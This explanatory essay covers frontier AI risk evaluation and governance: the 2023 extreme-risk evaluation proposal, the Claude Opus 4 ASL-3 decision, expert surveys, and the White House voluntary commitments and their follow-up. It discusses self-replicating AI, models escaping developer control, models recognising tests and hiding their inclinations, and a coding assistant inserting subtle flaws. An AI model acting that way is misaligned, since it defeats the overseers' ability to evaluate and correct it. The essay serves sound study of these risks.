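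ARC Evals wrote on its website in 2023 that it had not yet completed what it would consider an authoritative evaluation of any model. Its reassuring result was soon out of date anyway. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that AI systems copied themselves without human help, although copying itself is only part of what a model needs to survive on its own.

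### The May 2023 proposal

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* had 21 authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, and academics such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. It defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or comparable disruption to society and politics, such as a war between states. It left out accidents in which a model is bad at an important job, and risks that depend mainly on wider social and economic forces, because tests of the model would reveal less about those.

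Shevlane and colleagues divided the tests into two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations check whether it is inclined to. The first kind covers nine abilities:

- cyber-offense: finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems without being caught
- deception: telling believable lies and keeping track of what to hide
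- persuasion and manipulation: changing what people believe, or getting them to act against their principles
- political strategy: planning how to gain and use influence among many competing actors
- weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones
- long-horizon planning: carrying out plans with many steps and adapting them when something goes wrong
- AI development: building dangerous AI systems, or greatly speeding up people who do
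- situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and whether people are training, testing or using it
- self-proliferation: escaping its developer's control, earning money and running more copies of itself

A model doesn't need all nine. The authors thought the worst scenarios would combine several, and a user could supply whatever the model lacked.

Alignment is much harder to test than dangerous capabilities. One successful cyberattack in a test shows that a model can carry one out, but good behaviour in a thousand situations doesn't show how it will behave in the next one. For example, a model saying it doesn't mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it. ARC Evals had mostly put alignment aside for this generation of models. Barnes said refusals weren't much of an obstacle in its tests, so the only reason to feel safe was that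 the models weren't capable enough.

The paper's central rule is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Suppose a model can design a weapon but has refused every request to do so. The refusals don't affect its classification, but they matter at the next step. Before releasing the model, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

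The rule seems right to me for a bioweapon, but it is harder to apply to the rest of the list.

Developers are trying to build models that can plan over long periods and help with AI research, because such models are useful. Almost any strong model will therefore have some of the nine abilities to some degree, so decisions about training and release depend heavily on what level of each ability counts as too much.

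### One model's path through the tests

Under the proposal, a developer planning a model ten times larger than its last one, for example, would first test its existing model and some small experimental ones, and try to forecast what the large model would be able to do. If the small models were getting steadily better at breaking into computer systems, the developer could study why, change the training data or methods, train a smaller model than planned, or delay the run.

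Suppose the developer removes some of the data and goes ahead. It repeats the tests at regular intervals during training, and halfway through, the model is much better at hacking than forecast. The developer should now pause. Any change it makes has to address the underlying problem, because a developer can easily train a model to pass a particular test while leaving the danger in place. The paper compares such deliberate cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggests keeping some tests private. To make pauses bearable, it advises developers to keep other projects ready to use the idle computers and to avoid promising customers or investors a particular model by a particular date.

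Once the model is finished, the company's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors all test it. The company may decide not to release it, or may start with a few users and widen access as evidence builds that the model is safe. This resembles OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, but with much more testing before the first step. The company might also need to test the model before its own engineers use it, since a coding assistant could insert subtle flaws into their software. The company would also need security against thieves, its own staff and the model itself.

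Testing continues after release, because users find new uses for a model and the company may retrain it or connect it to new tools. If something goes wrong, the company can restrict the model or withdraw it. It should also report worrying results to other developers and to regulators, though the authors saw a risk that a rival may rush its own release after learning how capable the new model is. They suggested reporting alignment problems promptly, but dangerous abilities only when a model passes a fairly high threshold.

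### What the companies had to fill in

Shevlane and colleagues don't say how good at hacking the imaginary model has to be before the developer must pause. They write that "sufficiently concerning" results should warrant a delay or a pause, but they give no test scores or other numerical thresholds for any of the nine abilities. Evaluations feed into risk assessments, which "inform (or bind)" the company's decisions, so the paper doesn't settle whether the company has committed to acting on the results or can treat them as advice.

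"Model evaluation for extreme risks", published in May 2023, suggested that an auditor or regulator might eventually have to approve risky training runs. In the meantime, it asked developers to write their own policies for running the tests, reporting the results and responding to them. This was reasonable at the time, because hardly any of the tests existed and a precise threshold would have been a guess. But it left each company to choose which test results would require a response, and the employees who signed the paper did not commit their employers to anything. Four months later, Anthropic supplied some of the missing detail in its first responsible scaling policy, including a pass mark for its tests of autonomous replication.

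### Abilities that testers miss

The authors acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. Testers may not think of every route to a catastrophe, and some abilities appear suddenly at larger scale, which makes forecasts from small models unreliable. A model may also have abilities that nobody has found. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step made it much better at some problems.

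Hidden abilities were a smaller problem with GPT-4 than ARC Evals had feared. Before the model's release, the team forecast how often the public would get it to do things the testers had thought it couldn't do. In a July 2024 interview with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes said the number of surprises had been at the low end of what they expected, and that improvements had come mostly from OpenAI's continued training rather than from someone discovering a clever prompt. But she still knew of no systematic way to find the limit of a model's abilities, so failing a test remained weaker evidence that a model lacked an ability than passing was that it had one.

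### Neither safe nor dangerous

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, though it had not determined whether the model needed them. After testing, it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to somebody trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the decision as a precaution and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold.

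More than nine months later, Anthropic still couldn't show that the risk was high. An experiment shows why such evidence is hard to get. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (February 2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters off.

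In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The researchers had expected about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The researchers' best estimate from the pooled results was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

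Tests done on a computer have given more alarming results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This is compatible with the laboratory result, because answering questions about biology is different from keeping cells alive. Participants in both groups of the laboratory experiment rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. One worry in the 2023 proposal was that people would trust reassuring tests too much, but an alarming score can also mislead. The laboratory results cover only mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them to estimate the worst case.

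When the evidence is this ambiguous, the decision depends on whether the company has to show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. If stronger safeguards were required only once a model had been shown to be dangerous, Anthropic could have released Claude Opus 4 with its old ones. But its policy also required stronger safeguards when the company had not established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. ARC Evals had favoured this approach in 2023, when it asked developers for a "safety argument", a simple case that could be checked by experiment. One such argument was "This model can't replicate autonomously", and a developer would need a new argument once that stopped being true. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* is less clear, since it ties pauses to concerning results and doesn't explain what to do after an inconclusive one.

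It is easier to put the burden of proof on a company when failing to meet it means adding a filter than when it means pausing. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic still asks developers past certain thresholds for a "strong argument" that they are not significantly raising the risk of catastrophe, but Williams and Freund note that this appears only among its recommendations for the whole industry.

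### Models that recognise a test

Shevlane and colleagues also warned that a model with enough situational awareness could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. In 2023, Barnes thought testers could address this for a while by showing that a model wasn't capable of such deception, whatever its inclinations.

That answer is now much weaker. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked them which was which. They scored each model by how reliably it rated tests as more test-like than real use, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, so the best current models may well do better.

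Models can recognise a test when asked, and they also suspect unprompted that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% during training.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what a model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that said they were being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. Part of this link may exist because blatantly harmful requests are likely to provoke both suspicion and refusal. Other researchers have altered a model's internal representation of being tested and found that this changed its willingness to help with harmful requests, which is better evidence of cause and effect.

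However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying "this is a test" had little effect on what reasoning models did next. Another team found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

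This uncertainty is worse for alignment evaluations than for capability ones. If a model is hiding an ability, testers can train it on the task, and Barnes thought a model would have to be extraordinarily capable to keep its performance from improving. Testers have no equally good method for a model that is hiding its inclinations, because training it to behave well in tests may not change how it behaves elsewhere.

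*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case, reported by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Under the 2023 proposal, a developer needs very strong assurance of good behaviour before it releases a model with dangerous abilities, so a missing verdict should count against release. But the proposal leaves that decision to the developer's own policy.

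## What did experts want from AI companies, and what did the companies promise the White House?

In spring 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked specialists about a list of safety practices for AI companies. The specialists agreed with almost everything on the list, including that a company should pause development if it found sufficiently dangerous abilities in a model. In July, seven companies made eight promises to the White House that covered much of GovAI's list but did not include the pause.

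### Fifty things a company should do

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May. They rated up to 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and half of them finished within 11 minutes.

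On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed. Seven statements had 98% agreement (50 of 51 people), including that AI companies should run dangerous-capability evaluations, commission outside red-teaming, and commission third-party audits before deployment. OpenAI had called such audits important in February but had not promised them.

The statement on pausing was that companies "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". It averaged 1.6, with 92.2% of respondents agreeing and three-quarters strongly agreeing. Company staff averaged 1.4 and the other respondents 1.9. Only two people disagreed, and the published averages imply that both worked at AI companies. Schuett and colleagues did not find the gap between company staff and the others statistically significant. The gap is about two and a half times its standard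 error, which would be notable for a single question, but with 50 statements a gap of that size can easily arise by chance.

Company staff were also less supportive of telling a government before deploying a powerful model (0.5, against 1.2 for the others) and of registering large training runs with a government (0.9 against 1.3). These differences weren't significant either, though all three concern rules that could slow a company down or give a government a role in its work.

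The idea that companies should notify one another before deploying powerful models had the lowest average score, 0.4. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents for their reasons, but thought some might have considered such notification unrealistic. They noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-4 and Claude on the same day, which may or may not have been a coincidence. The statement with the most disagreement, 16.2%, was that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones.

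Respondents also suggested 50 practices that the survey had left out. Two wanted every company to have a merge-and-assist clause like the one in OpenAI's Charter. One wanted companies to set "red lines" for their work in advance.

### How much the agreement is worth

Abstract statements are easy to agree with. Two people can both strongly support pausing when a model is "sufficiently dangerous" even if one would have paused after GPT-4 and the other expects no such model for decades. Schuett and colleagues did not specify when companies should adopt each practice, and they suspected that more detailed statements would have got less support. They called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because people can work out the details of a popular idea later. That reasoning is fair for red-teaming, where the details are mostly about how much to do, but the hard part of pausing is deciding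 when, which the survey did not address.

Schuett and colleagues also chose the sample themselves, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew of. Of the 51 respondents, 25 worked at the companies the survey was about. Eleven of the 33 who agreed to be named were at Google DeepMind, including Toby Shevlane, the lead author of the May 2023 proposal on testing for extreme risks. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, also took part. Many of the statements were based on things companies already did or had said they would do, so some respondents were in effect rating their own employers' plans. Schuett and colleagues suggested that later surveys include more people from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety.

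One statistical result needs more caution than the paper gives it. Company staff liked the list as a whole better than academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16, and Schuett and colleagues report that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first has the higher score. The paper gives this count, U, as 325,295, but 25 company staff and 13 academics make only 325 pairs, so U can't exceed 325.

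They probably entered each rating as if it came from a different person. Twenty-five people rating 50 statements give up to 1,250 ratings and 13 people give up to 650, so the maximum number of pairs rises to 812,500. But one person's ratings are not independent. Somebody who ticks "strongly agree" out of habit adds up to 50 high scores, so a handful of enthusiasts can make a difference between two groups look almost certain. The U of 1,106,715 for the comparison with civil society is also too high, even for pooled ratings from groups of the stated sizes. Company staff may really have been keener, but the test is poor evidence for it. The problem doesn't affect the percentages for each statement, which are simple counts.

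The survey shows that hardly anyone who was already thinking about the risks of AGI in spring 2023 opposed pausing in principle.

Twenty-one people also joined a workshop on 5 May to discuss what was preventing companies from settling on good practices. They mentioned the lack of agreed criteria for evaluations, the incentive to race, and antitrust law, which can make it risky for competitors to cooperate. Another obstacle was the worry that a company that documents a risk may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. Participants wanted some means of enforcing the practices and suggested that a third party could check whether companies were following them.

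### The eight commitments

The day before the workshop, Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. On 21 July, President Biden brought in seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to announce what the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls a critical step toward responsible AI. The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments:

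1. red-team models, both internally and with outside experts
2. work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
5. develop ways to show that audio or images are AI-generated, such as watermarks
6. publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
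7. prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy
8. develop frontier AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change

The last of these mostly commits the companies to something they were going to do anyway. The first and third matter most for catastrophic risk.

Under the first commitment, companies must pay significant attention to five kinds of risk when they red-team a major public release. They should check whether the model makes it easier to develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it helps people find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and what it can do when connected to tools or physical equipment. They should also check whether it can copy itself, the ability ARC Evals had chosen as its first threshold, and whether it causes social harms such as discrimination.

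Under the third commitment, companies must treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. Only people who need the weights for their jobs should have access, the company should run a programme to detect insider threats, and staff should store and use the weights in a suitably secure environment. These measures would reduce the risk of theft, but a company could still choose to publish its weights. The only conditions in the White House's summary are that companies release weights intentionally and after considering the security risks.

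### Which models count

The full text is much narrower than the summary, which suggests that companies will test all their AI systems before release, as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted within days. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". At the time, that meant models better than GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan, or DALL-E 2 for images. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), concluded that the promises covered only the next generation of models.

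This limit is defensible, because new dangers are most likely to appear in the most capable models and a company shouldn't have to run bioweapons tests on every small chatbot. But it makes one company's duties depend on another's progress. If Inflection had trained its best model yet and it was still slightly weaker than GPT-4, Inflection would not have had to red-team it. It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means the day of each release, a company that always stays just behind the leader never has to test its models.

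On 12 September, eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were likely to build a model better than GPT-4 soon, so under the July wording they would have promised very little. The new version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one, so it would have covered the hypothetical Inflection model.

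The new limit still has a gap because it compares models by their overall power. A company would not have to test a smaller, cheaper model that was just as good as its flagship at designing pathogens. The September text is also less strict in places. Companies need to consider the five kinds of risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they can share information only in ways consistent with their contracts. It is also unclear whether the first seven companies adopted the new limit, since the copy OpenAI published in *Moving AI governance forward* has the July wording.

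### What happens after a bad test

None of the eight commitments requires a company to do anything in particular if a test goes badly. The sixth comes closest. It requires companies to report the results of adversarial tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", which implies that someone will decide whether the model is fit. But a company could find a model unfit, report that, and release it anyway without breaking the commitment.

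The introduction sounds stricter. In it, the White House wrote that companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them to the public. It defined this duty as testing the systems, letting outsiders test them, assessing the risks and publishing the results, but didn't include holding a product back.

Read as a conditional commitment, the pledge to the White House has the release of a more powerful model as its trigger, and the obligation is to test the model and report on it. The test results trigger no further obligations. The red-teaming commitment covers only public releases, so a company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for internal use would have to guard the weights but not test the model. The survey respondents, by contrast, had supported pausing development itself.

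Comparing the commitments with the survey makes the omission stand out:

| Practice | Average score in the survey | White House commitments, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 1.88 | Yes, as part of red-teaming |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 1.80 | Outside experts help with red-teaming, but no audit |
| Pausing development if a model is dangerous enough | 1.61 | No |
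| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 1.50 | Yes |
| Publishing the results of risk assessments | 1.43 | Largely, through public reports |
| Registering large training runs with a government | 1.06 | No |
| Notifying a government before deployment | 0.90 | No |

Experts supported pausing almost as strongly as testing, and more strongly than several things the companies did promise. The practices that the White House left out could all have delayed a product or given somebody else a say in it, which may partly explain why the companies didn't promise them. Schuett and colleagues had also written that nobody had worked out what a company should do after finding a dangerous ability, or whether competitors could coordinate a pause, so a clause on pausing drafted in July 2023 might have been no more precise than the survey's "sufficiently dangerous". The White House could still have asked each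 company to write down its own stopping point, which would not have required any agreement on where that point should be.

The agreement also set up no way to check whether companies kept their word. VentureBeat noted in *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* that the commitments were not enforceable, and quoted Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, calling them a "small but positive first step". The White House also described them as a first step towards binding rules.

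### Did the companies keep their word?

Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The most thorough check on all sixteen came a year later in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), which broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the official wording. The red-teaming questions, for example, covered whether a company did it internally, used outsiders, and addressed all the listed risks. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only material the company had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

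The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September 2023.

Companies scored worst in the areas where the danger is greatest. They averaged 35% on red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk on the list. Those two were also the only companies to show that they were sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies got the points automatically because they made no models that generate audio or images.

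The protection of model weights had the lowest average score, which Wang and colleagues give as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which they list among the companies that scored nothing but give full marks in their table of scores. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published no evidence of meeting any part of this commitment.

Companies that scored zero on securing their weights may still have protected them. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, so a zero means the researchers found no evidence. Only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The study is therefore better evidence of how much companies disclosed than of what they did, and it is probably least reliable on security.

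Other limits make the scores too generous or hard to interpret. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All 30 questions count equally, so testing for bioweapons earns a company no more credit than teaching the public about AI, which none of the sixteen companies did. Wang and colleagues also scored each company on its flagship model without first establishing that the model was powerful enough for the commitments to cover it, so some companies may have lost points for things they never promised. And they could not tell how much of this work companies would have done without the commitments.

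They drew every question from the official text, so they also had no questions about what a company did after a bad test result. A company could have scored 100% and still released a model that failed all its safety tests.

### Where the commitments stand in 2026

The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid the commitments. Congress has not passed a law to replace them. The commitments don't specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that the EU's AI Act already covers many of the same issues. No signatory appears to have made that argument publicly, so the commitments are probably still formally in effect.

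In early 2025 the watchdog group the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed its White House commitments from its website. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). His reply is somewhat reassuring, but the episode shows how easily a voluntary promise can disappear from public view.

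On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All of these companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had also signed in 2023 but did not sign the new agreement. The six companies that signed promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The controls include monitoring what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

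Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. On 3 December, the companies and the leaders of Trump's AI task force agreed on deadlines for the accord's four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

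An outside auditor is more than the companies promised in 2023, and close to something 98% of the survey's respondents wanted. But the survey asked about audits of models, whereas these auditors will assess a company's controls and may not test a model themselves. The steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe have the same gap as the 2023 commitments, because the auditor reports to a committee of the board, and the board decides what to do about a bad report.
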